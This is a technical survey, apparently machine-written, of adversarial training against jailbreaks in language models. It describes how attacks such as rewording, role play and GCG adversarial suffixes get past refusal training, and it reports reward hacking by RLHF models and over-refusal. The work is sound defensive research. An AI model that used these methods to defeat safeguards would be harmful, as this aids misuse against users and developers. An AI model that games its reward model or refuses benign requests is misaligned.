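# Adversarial training of language models on discrete jailbreak prompts

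## Jailbreak prompts, refusal training and the adversarial training problem

Adversarial training on jailbreak prompts is a way to make large language models harder to misuse. Developers collect or compute prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. They pair each prompt with the response they want instead, usually a refusal, and train the model further on these pairs. The prompts are discrete, meaning they consist of real text a user could type. The technique comes from image recognition, where researchers trained classifiers on deliberately distorted pictures, and adapting it to text has been difficult.

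Language models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks after ordinary safety training. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every model did poorly against at least one attack, though no attack succeeded against every model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, still described language models as highly susceptible.

### How a model learns to refuse

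A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, which Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write as

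$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{|y|}p_\theta(y_i\mid x\oplus y_{1:i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\theta$ is the model's weights (the numbers that training changes), and $\oplus$ joins two strings. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36. Training uses the negative logarithm of this probability as a loss, which is a quantity it tries to make small. The loss in this example is about 1.02, and it shrinks towards zero as the response becomes certain.

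After its initial training on large text collections, a language model only continues text, and developers then fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers use the same methods to train refusal, adding harmful requests to the data and making a refusal the demonstrated or preferred response. Mazeika and colleagues call the result a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines. Because the model learns to refuse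 from examples rather than from an explicit rule, it may not refuse a harmful request worded unlike those examples.

### Discrete attacks and continuous perturbations

A jailbreak prompt exploits that gap. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the attacker takes a harmful request that the safety-trained model would normally refuse, transforms it into a new prompt and sends that instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automatic, decides that the response fulfils the intent of the *original* request. The judge does not see the transformed prompt, because the transformation may have made the request unrecognisable. Some attackers have only black-box access, so they see only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box attackers can also read the weights and compute gradients, which show how the output would change if each internal number changed slightly. A developer always has white-box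 access to its own model and can use that access during training.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for limericks, but it writes one when a user asks for "a funny five-line poem that rhymes AABBA". This is a discrete attack that rewords the whole request, as role play and persuasion do. Other discrete attacks leave the request unchanged and append an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that a search program has chosen because it makes the model more likely to comply. The standard program is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The suffix often looks like gibberish, but it consists of tokens that anyone could paste into a chat window.

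A continuous perturbation changes a token's embedding, the long list of numbers a model looks up before it processes the token. Someone running the limerick model on their own machine could change one number in the embedding of "limerick" from 0.21 to 0.23, another from −0.40 to −0.43, and so on until the model complied. The altered list generally matches no token, as *MIXAT* (2025) points out, so no user could type the attack. Continuous perturbations are attractive for training because gradients lead directly to a damaging change, which makes them fast to find.

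Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that training a model on continuous attacks, which use inputs that cannot be typed as text, also protected it against several discrete attacks. Fu and Wang have since proved a bound that helps explain this result, but only for a simplified linear model solving regression problems. However, *MIXAT* reports that language models trained on continuous attacks remain vulnerable to a varied set of text attacks.

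### The min-max problem

The usual mathematical statement comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner maximization searches a permitted set $\mathcal S$ for the change $\delta$ that gives the model the highest loss $L$. This search is an attack on the current model. The outer minimization chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the average of these worst-case losses over the data $\mathcal D$ as small as possible. In practice, a training program alternates between the two. It attacks a batch of examples, takes an ordinary training step on the attacked versions, and attacks again because the updated model has different weak points.

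Mądry and colleagues valued the formula because it guarantees that if the loss is small for every permitted change, no permitted change can fool the model. This guarantee covers only changes in the set $\mathcal S$, and it depends on the inner search finding the worst case.

For a language model, the developer has to decide what the inner search may range over. *MIXAT* fits the main options into one notation.

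| Search set | What it contains | How one searches it |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal R(x)$ | Rephrasings of the request $x$ | People or another model write candidates |
| $x\oplus\mathcal V^k$ | The request followed by any $k$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal V$ | A program swaps tokens and keeps improvements |
| $\mathcal B(x,\epsilon)$ | The request's embeddings, moved by no more than a distance $\epsilon$ | Gradient steps |

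A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible 20-token suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues describe searching them as a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions, and judge that it takes too much computation to run during training on large datasets. Any practical search tests only a tiny fraction of these suffixes, so the prompt it returns is a bad case but not necessarily the worst.

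The objective changes too. An attack on a classifier can push towards any wrong label. An attack on a language model usually pushes towards one particular harmful answer. Write $y_h$ for that answer, $y_s$ for the safe response and $\mathcal N(x)$ for whichever search set the developer has chosen. The inner search then looks for

$$\hat x=\arg\max_{x'\in\mathcal N(x)}\log p_\theta(y_h\mid x')$$

and the outer update, in the form that Fu and Wang take from HarmBench, solves

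$$\min_\theta\;-\mathbb E_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log p_\theta(y_s\mid\hat x)+\log\big(1-p_\theta(y_h\mid\hat x)\big)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first logarithm gives the toward loss, which raises the probability of the refusal. The second gives the away loss, which lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The last term trains the model on everyday requests and their normal answers. Training without this term can produce a model that refuses everything, according to Xhonneux and colleagues.

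Strictly speaking, this is no longer a min-max problem, although researchers still call it one. The inner search makes a specific harmful answer likely, while the outer update minimizes a different quantity. Even a perfect inner search would therefore guarantee less than it does for images, because the model could learn to avoid the answer $y_h$ and still give a differently worded answer that did the same harm. *MIXAT* gives this as the reason for combining the two losses.

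Developers also use the name "adversarial training" for fine-tuning on static attack data, a set of prompts fixed beforehand, with no inner search in the training loop. Xhonneux and colleagues count this as data augmentation because it never adapts to the model's current worst case. Methods that use dynamic attack data, such as R2D2 from the HarmBench paper, recompute the prompts as the model changes.

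### What changes between images and text

The inner search works well on images. Mądry and colleagues restarted their gradient search from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. A standard search was therefore probably finding attacks about as strong as any gradient method could find. Even so, training on these attacks protected the networks only partially. Under the strongest attacks tested, they kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

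Text cannot be changed by tiny amounts, as a pixel's brightness can. The gradient at a token's embedding usually points towards a location that matches no token, so a search program can use it only as a hint and must test real substitutions one after another. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random. They also note that human experts were still finding stronger attacks than the automatic methods, often by using personas, long conversations and other tricks that are hard to express as an optimization problem.

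Jailbreaks also have no limit on the size of the change. For images, the bound on $\delta$ is there to keep the correct label the same. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a model that answers "dog" is right. A jailbreak does not need to resemble the original request, because harmful instructions are harmful whatever the user typed to get them. HarmBench's appendix therefore allows all possible inputs. It also concludes that adversarial training for images makes a model smoother, so that similar inputs get similar outputs, whereas for jailbreaks it restricts what the model may output at all.

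There is also no formal test for which of a language model's outputs count as harmful. The model can give the same harmful help as an essay, a list or a piece of code. A digit classifier, by contrast, can give only nine wrong answers for an image, and a program can recognize all of them.

Some researchers think the problem is easier for text than for images, because an image classifier must still label real cats correctly, while a language model need only never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues describe this argument and reply that attackers can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the model must never do, let alone test it. They concede that researchers could bound the problem artificially, for instance by allowing only prefixes of fixed length. Training on suffixes similarly gives the inner search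 a definite space, but success there establishes little about robustness to rephrasing or role play.

### Measuring robustness

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). For a harmful behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ produces $N$ test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ against a target model $f$, and HarmBench defines

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f_T(x_i),y\big)$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's response, cut off after $T$ tokens, and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If 30 prompts out of 100 work, the ASR is 30%. A lower figure means a more robust model, provided that everything else in the formula stays fixed. It seldom does.

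Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the response length $T$ alone could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the older judges, which only searched responses for set phrases. Earlier papers had not standardized this length, but HarmBench now fixes it at 512 tokens. Mazeika and colleagues also found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. Definitions of success vary too. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour as a success even if the resulting code would not run, so its ASR measures compliance more than real danger.

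The attack budget, or number of tries an attacker gets, can affect the success rate more than the attack itself. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examine a published comparison in which GCG scored 0.31 and a rival method 0.89. GCG's score was based on one response per request, while the rival's was based on the best of 392. A request that succeeds on only 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability $1-0.99^{392}\approx0.98$, so the two scores measure different things. The researchers also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an early model with a reputation for caution, 50 times each at a setting that makes responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. This figure probably overstates how well repetition works, since they also found that many requests in this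 set break no reasonable policy. The result still shows that a high success rate over many tries is weak evidence of an attack's ingenuity.

Pooling different attacks raises the figure again. *MIXAT* counts a request as broken if at least one attack in a suite succeeds. On one 7-billion-parameter model trained with continuous perturbations, no single attack broke more than 42.5% of the requests, but together the attacks broke 70%. The 70% figure is the relevant one for a defender whose attackers can try any method.

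Then there is the judge. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, a judge that catches a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures will report, on average,

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true jailbreak success rate of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second. Judge errors distort the reported rate most for well-defended models. If the true rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, the reported rate is $0.9\times0.02+0.05\times0.98$, or 6.7%, and most of the apparent jailbreaks are failed attacks that the judge wrongly flagged.

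HarmBench's own judge agreed with human labels on 93% of its validation set, compared with 64% to 88% for the alternatives. A small later comparison in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) put the HarmBench judge at 82% and another judge, ShieldLM, at 69%. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, two recent judges disagreed by about 30% on the ASR of the same two models.

The most negative results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels to check four judges on the outputs of four models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% on a larger Gemma model's. The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision,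 the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this adjustment moved Best-of-N, which samples responses to randomly altered copies of a prompt, from the highest success rate to the lowest.

People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the easy cases, especially plain refusals, are mostly missing. The near-chance scores therefore do not contradict HarmBench's 93%, which comes from a different mix of responses. But the scores still matter because an ASR counts flagged responses, and an attack that samples thousands of responses gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

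Comparing a model before and after adversarial training, with the same prompts, budget, response length and judge, removes much of this problem. Some of it remains because training changes the model's writing style as well as what it refuses, and the judge's error rate can change with the style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test adversarially trained models, but warns that defences which make a model produce meaningless text may cause even more judge errors. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack, which few jailbreak studies do.

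## Human-written attacks in fine-tuning and RLHF

People wrote the first attack prompts used in this kind of training. Developers hired crowdworkers or specialists to make a model misbehave, an exercise called red teaming, and then trained on those prompts. In the min-max problem, the red team does the inner search. People search slowly, but they can try any wording they think of, and their prompts resemble what a real user might type.

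### From the keyboard to a weight update

Meta's Llama 2 Chat models went through every stage of the process. In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to write attacks by combining a risk category, such as crime or unqualified medical advice, with an attack vector, or style of asking. The vectors included false premises, misspellings, metaphors, role play, appeals to authority and languages other than English. After writing a prompt that might draw out an unsafe response, the annotator wrote the response the model should give instead. Under the guidelines, a good response dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and added useful information where possible, rather than only refusing.

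The team added these pairs to the ordinary examples in supervised fine-tuning. The loss was computed only on the response tokens, so the model learned to answer attacks but not to write them. This is the toward loss without an away loss. A few thousand safe demonstrations were enough. By then the model's safe responses were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and the team moved on to RLHF.

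In RLHF, annotators still write the attacks but no longer write the responses. Two variants of the model each respond to the prompt, and the annotator picks the safer response. The result is a preference pair, with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. A reward model with its own weights $\phi$ gives each response a score $r_\phi$, and training makes this loss small:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

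Suppose an annotator attacks the limerick model by asking for "a funny five-line poem that rhymes AABBA". Of two responses, the poem and a polite refusal, the annotator prefers the refusal. An untrained reward model scores the refusal at 0.4 and the poem at 1.0. The difference is −0.6, so the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the refusal is $\sigma(-0.6) \approx 0.35$, and the loss is 1.04. After training on many such pairs, the refusal might score 1.5 and the poem −0.5. The difference is now 2, the estimated probability is $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, and the loss is 0.13.

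To change the language model itself, the developer then has it respond to the attack prompts again and trains it towards the responses that score well. Touvron and colleagues first used rejection sampling, drawing several responses to each prompt and fine-tuning the model on the one with the highest score. Later they added Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps sampling from the model as it changes. They ran rejection sampling only on their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on its responses.

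A model trained this way can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_\phi-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the response probabilities of the current model $\pi$ have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so with $\lambda=0.001$ the penalty was typically less than 0.1, much smaller than the gap of 2 in the limerick example. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

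Touvron and colleagues also reused the attack prompts for context distillation. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an attack, collected the model's response, and fine-tuned the model to give that response without the instruction. When the model already handled an attack well, the instruction could make its response vaguer, so they kept the new response only if the reward model scored it above the old one.

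Much therefore depends on the reward model, and its preference pairs are less clear-cut than the limerick example. In *Llama 2*, the annotator chose a safe response over an unsafe one in only 18% of the safety comparisons. Both responses were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in the remaining 35%, which trained the reward model to rank one unsafe response above another. On held-out comparisons, the safety reward model agreed with the annotators 64.5% of the time overall. Agreement was 94.3% when they had rated one response "significantly better", but only 55.3% when they saw almost no difference.

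### Breaking and fixing classifiers and chatbots

The cycle of attack and retraining is older than RLHF for chat models. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook AI Research applied it to a classifier that labelled messages as offensive or safe. They first trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write offensive messages that it would label as safe. They could score up to five points, with two tries at each. The researchers retrained the classifier on 1,000 successful messages and had the workers attack the new version. Over three rounds, the workers' average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6.

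Dinan and colleagues also ran a control, in which workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat. They compared classifiers by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flags that were correct. On held-out attacks, the classifier trained on the control messages scored 41.8 and the one trained on attacks scored 67.6. The test favoured the second classifier, because its training data came from the same rounds as the test attacks. But both training sets were written by people and equal in size, so the advantage came from having a classifier to beat. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the control messages but in only 2.6% of the first round of attacks and 1.2% of the third. Instead of profanity, workers turned to negation, figures of speech and insults that take some knowledge of the world to recognize. The gain in robustness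 came with a drop in F1 on the original Wikipedia comments, from 83.3 to 78.0.

The researchers then required workers to add an offensive reply to an existing conversation, and their average score rose again, to 2.89, against the best classifier from the earlier rounds. In one example, a speaker mentions a love of reading and the other replies that reading the menu doesn't count, a sentence that is harmless by itself. Three rounds of fixes had made the classifier much harder to fool with single messages, but the new format restored a good part of the attackers' advantage.

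The same laboratory next had crowdworkers try to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies in 5,784 conversations (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*). About 40% of the 78,874 messages were offensive, and the chatbots had produced a third of those. The workers improved with practice, both within a conversation and from one task to the next. When the researchers told workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing, the odds of an unsafe reply roughly doubled according to the workers' own labels, but rose by only about a fifth according to independent raters.

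Xu and colleagues tested two defences. One was a separate classifier that blocked unsafe messages and changed the subject. In the other, which they called baking in, they used a classifier to flag unsafe training examples, replaced the reply in each with a change of subject, and trained the chatbot on the edited data. This second defence is closer to today's refusal training. An earlier version of the work, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), gives an example in which a user says they hate everyone. The original reply was hateful in return, and the edited one suggested talking about a chain of party shops. Deleting the flagged examples worked less well, because a chatbot that has never seen hostile input has not learned how to answer it and may copy it.

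On 180 adversarial conversations, the unprotected chatbot gave safe replies 55% of the time and the baked-in version 78.3%. Filtering with the older classifiers brought the figure to 83.9%, and a filter trained on the new attack conversations reached 94.4%. Human attacks clearly improved the filter, but the experiment is weaker evidence about their value for training the chatbot itself, because the baked-in version learned from ordinary conversations that the older classifiers had flagged.

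### How long an attacker needs

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research measured the time attackers spent, because a success rate depends on how hard the attackers try. They chose a deliberately simple task, in which a language model had to continue a short story with one sentence in which no character was injured. A classifier checked each continuation, and the system failed if the classifier let an injury through.

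The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. They then added three kinds of attack data, retraining each time. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased earlier attacks to give 12,514 more. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 rewrites with a tool that used gradients to highlight the words that most affected the classifier's score, and suggested replacements that would lower it. In effect, the contractors guided a token search and made sure that the text still made sense. For every attack example they added, the researchers removed an ordinary one, so that any improvement would not be due to a larger training set.

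Ziegler and colleagues report these average times for a contractor to find one successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method of attack | Original classifier | After all three kinds of attack data |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time attackers needed, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. But a contractor with the tool could still beat the final classifier in under half an hour, far short of the project's goal of avoiding even a single catastrophic failure. Attacks that beat the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Training had apparently created no new weaknesses, but three kinds of attack had failed to expose some that were there from the start.

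The injuries that got past the classifiers also became milder. In a sample of ten attacks on each classifier, the worst to pass the original mentioned a character's missing hand, while the worst to pass the final one only implied a death. This evidence is weak because a single researcher rated the attacks. The change may also reflect the contractors' habits, since members of the research team used other methods on the trained classifiers and got more explicit injuries through.

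Adversarial training brought no visible improvement on ordinary stories. In a fresh sample of 100,033 excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier, including the one without adversarial training, missed only two or three of them. The researchers had set a very strict threshold, so the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This hardly affected quality because the story model could generate another continuation, whereas a chat model that refuses a harmless request doesn't automatically try again.

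### Red teams and RLHF at scale

Anthropic applied the reward-model approach to much larger models in 2022. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to 52-billion-parameter models that offered two responses at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better response, while red-teamers picked the more harmful one and continued the conversation from there. For training, the red-teamers' choices were reversed, so the less harmful response was treated as the preferred one. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data or only on red-teaming data did much worse than chance on the other kind, so Bai and colleagues mixed them. The resulting chat models were much less harmful than models trained on helpfulness alone, and crowdworkers found them far harder to break.

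Asking red-teamers to choose the more harmful response let them explore how badly a model could behave, but it left few examples of good responses to attacks after the first turn. A model could earn a high score by declining, which is easier to learn than being helpful. Early versions recommended therapy in response to almost any expression of unhappiness. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have workers choose the best response. Touvron and colleagues' annotators chose the safest one.

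Errors in the reward model can also misdirect training. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the data and used only one of them to train the chat model. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the chat model had begun to exploit its errors. To address this, they collected new comparisons from the latest chat models roughly every week for five weeks. These later batches included 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but no red-teaming ones, so the attack data stayed essentially static as the chat model changed. Of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, 42,000 came from attacks on the project's first model and 2,000 from attacks on a model that picked the best of several responses.

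In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) examined how hard language models were to attack. They recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. At each size they tested a plain language model, a model prompted with examples of good behaviour, an RLHF model, and a model that generated 16 responses and showed only the two that a reward model rated least harmful. Workers did not know which type they were attacking. RLHF models became harder to attack as their size increased, while the other types showed no such trend. The models that showed only the two least harmful responses were the hardest to attack overall, though often because their answers were evasive.

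The trend with size appears in the reward model's harmlessness scores, which the RLHF models were trained to maximize, so it is weak evidence that larger models gain more from human attack data. When Ganguli and colleagues instead used the workers' ratings of their own success, they found no clear trend with size. Those ratings are noisy, though. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks, and their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

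With Llama 2, Meta repeated the attacks as the model changed, in effect updating the attack data on a scale of weeks. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that a red team of 350 people from varied professions wrote attacks in multiple rounds over several months. Preference data arrived weekly, and Touvron and colleagues trained five successive RLHF versions, collecting new comparisons from the latest model before each round of tuning.

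They also tested how much safety data mattered. They trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding anywhere from none to all of roughly 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data rose, average safety scores improved, the worst responses gradually disappeared and helpfulness scores stayed level. The scores came from Meta's own reward models, so this test has the same weakness as Ganguli and colleagues' trend. Over-refusal also grew, affecting only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

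In HarmBench, an independent evaluation, Mazeika and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat was the existing model most robust to GCG until they trained their own model, R2D2, and that Llama 2 Chat remained the most robust to many other attacks. Its robustness to GCG is a little surprising, since Meta's annotators wrote meaningful prompts, unlike GCG's suffixes. Human attacks may have taught the model something general about harmful requests. But nobody compared it with a version trained without the red team, and its training also included context distillation and more than 1.4 million comparisons on helpfulness and safety, so it is unknown how much the red team contributed.

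### Cost, coverage and the value of more human attacks

A single human-written attack is cheap. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attempt. All 38,961 attempts would cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 at that rate, before fees and reviewers' wages. Workers considered about 35% of their attempts successful, so each success cost around $4 to $5.50. Finding successful attacks takes more work as the model improves. At Ziegler and colleagues' final rates, 1,000 new successes would take about 430 hours with the tool and 730 hours by hand, and the developer would need a new set after each round of training.

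Paying for more attacks does not increase their variety proportionally. In Ganguli and colleagues' dataset, about 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another, because the pay rewarded speed. Nobody tried to make the models write malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. Workers who asked for bomb-making instructions did not necessarily know enough chemistry to judge whether the responses would work.

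The most telling gap in Anthropic's released dataset is the absence of role-play attacks, although staff found in informal tests that the RLHF model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character. By 2023, Meta's list of attack vectors included role play. Developers add to such lists as they learn of new tactics, and annotators who follow them mostly produce variations on known tactics. Developers have since also collected tactics from real users' chats. The method does not cover optimized suffixes, because a person trying to persuade a chatbot is unlikely to type one.

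Developers soon looked for ways to use less human labour. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, kept human feedback for helpfulness but used AI feedback to train for harmlessness. More recent evidence suggests that people now contribute more by inventing tactics than by writing large numbers of prompts. The 2026 *SoK* survey by Feiyue Xu and colleagues compares 34 attack methods and finds that most still rely heavily on human-designed strategies, which tend to recycle fixed patterns. All six methods in which another language model writes and refines the prompts get the survey's top rating for variety, which requires more than 100 versions of a prompt for one harmful goal. None of the eight methods built on human-designed strategies gets that rating. Rando and colleagues' observation in 2025 that human experts still found stronger attacks than automatic methods is consistent with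 these findings, because a hundred rewordings of one idea may be less useful to a developer than a single new idea.

Neither publication measures how much 1,000 more human attacks would improve a model already trained on machine-written ones. Dinan and colleagues' control could be adapted to measure this by training one model on human attacks and another on an equal number of machine-written attacks, then having new attackers test both. The test would have to include tactics that appear in neither training set, since their classifier lost much of its advantage once attackers could reply within a conversation.

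## How an adversarial suffix is searched for and what one costs

Programs find optimized suffixes by searching for them. The search is hard because there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes and the gradients seldom point to a real token. Before 2023, researchers tried several automatic search methods on safety-trained models, but these often failed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which found working suffixes reliably.

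### How GCG chooses tokens

GCG needs a score to improve. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model begins its response by agreeing to the request. For the limerick model, this target opening might be "Sure, here is a limerick". If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $t$ the target opening, the loss is

$$L(s)=-\log p_\theta(t\mid x\oplus s)$$

If the model gives the opening a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. A suffix that raises the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69. The search can ignore the rest of the response because a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to comply. Scoring a complete harmful answer would limit the search to one of many possible wordings, while scoring only the first word would favor suffixes that change the subject.

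Each step of GCG starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes the text and the program reads off the loss. A backward pass then retraces the calculation to find how the loss depends on the input. For this purpose, the program represents each suffix token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other. The gradient $g$ therefore has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and the predicted effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is

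$$\Delta L\approx g_b-g_a$$

Suppose the entry is 0.2 for the current token and −0.7 for another. The formula predicts that switching to the other token will lower the loss by 0.9. But a swap is too large a change for the formula to be exact, so the loss might fall by only 0.1, or rise.

GCG therefore uses these predictions only to shortlist single-token swaps. A 20-token suffix allows 640,000 of them. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, GCG shortlisted the 256 most promising replacements at each position, or 5,120 swaps, and picked 512 of them at random. It ran a forward pass on each, kept the one with the lowest loss, and started the next step from there. It repeated this 500 times.

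Most of GCG's method came from earlier work. HotFlip (2017) used gradients to rank token swaps, and AutoPrompt (2020) also tested top-ranked swaps by running the model on them. AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position per step, whereas GCG spreads its tests over the whole suffix. With the same number of tests, this small change raised the success rate at making a model output an exact harmful string from 25% to 88% on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and from 3% to 57% on Llama 2 7B Chat. PEZ and GBDA, which optimize a continuous stand-in for the tokens, produced no exact matches on either model. Testing real tokens therefore matters a great deal, and it accounts for most of GCG's compute.

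### The cost of one suffix

Evaluating 512 candidates at each of 500 steps takes $512\times500=256{,}000$ forward passes. *SmoothLLM* (2023), a paper on defending against such suffixes, gives the same figure and calls it a slight underestimate, because each step needs one more forward pass to compute the loss. With that pass and the backward pass that follows it, the search takes 256,500 forward passes and 500 backward passes for a single prompt.

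Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one test case for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At Zou and colleagues' settings, that would mean testing about 210 candidates a second. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) sampled 5,000 harmful requests for their experiments in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. Finding one suffix for each request in a training set of that size would take about 1,670 A100-hours, or 70 days on one processor. Those suffixes would all target the model as it was before training, so a developer carrying out the inner search in full would have to start again whenever the weights changed.

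The alternatives are far cheaper. Yu and colleagues count one forward and one backward pass for an ordinary refusal-training step, and 11 of each for a step that includes a continuous attack. Ten of those 11 go on finding the perturbation and the last on the weight update. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step costs about as much as three forward passes. On texts of equal length, the comparison looks like this:

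| Task, for one example | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost in ordinary training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuous perturbation, 10 gradient steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GCG suffix, 500 steps | 256,500 | 500 | about 86,000 |

Xhonneux and colleagues give a much smaller gap, calculating that an attack in R2D2 takes about 128.5 times as much computation as one of their continuous attacks. However, R2D2 keeps its suffixes from one update to the next and runs only five GCG steps on a suffix each time. Those five steps take 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, a total of 2,570, compared with 20 for a continuous attack. Running the full 500 steps on a new suffix would take 100 times as many passes, or 12,850 times as many as the continuous attack.

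Even continuous attacks add noticeably to the computation needed for training. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight gradient steps of attack account for about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations in a model's inner layers.

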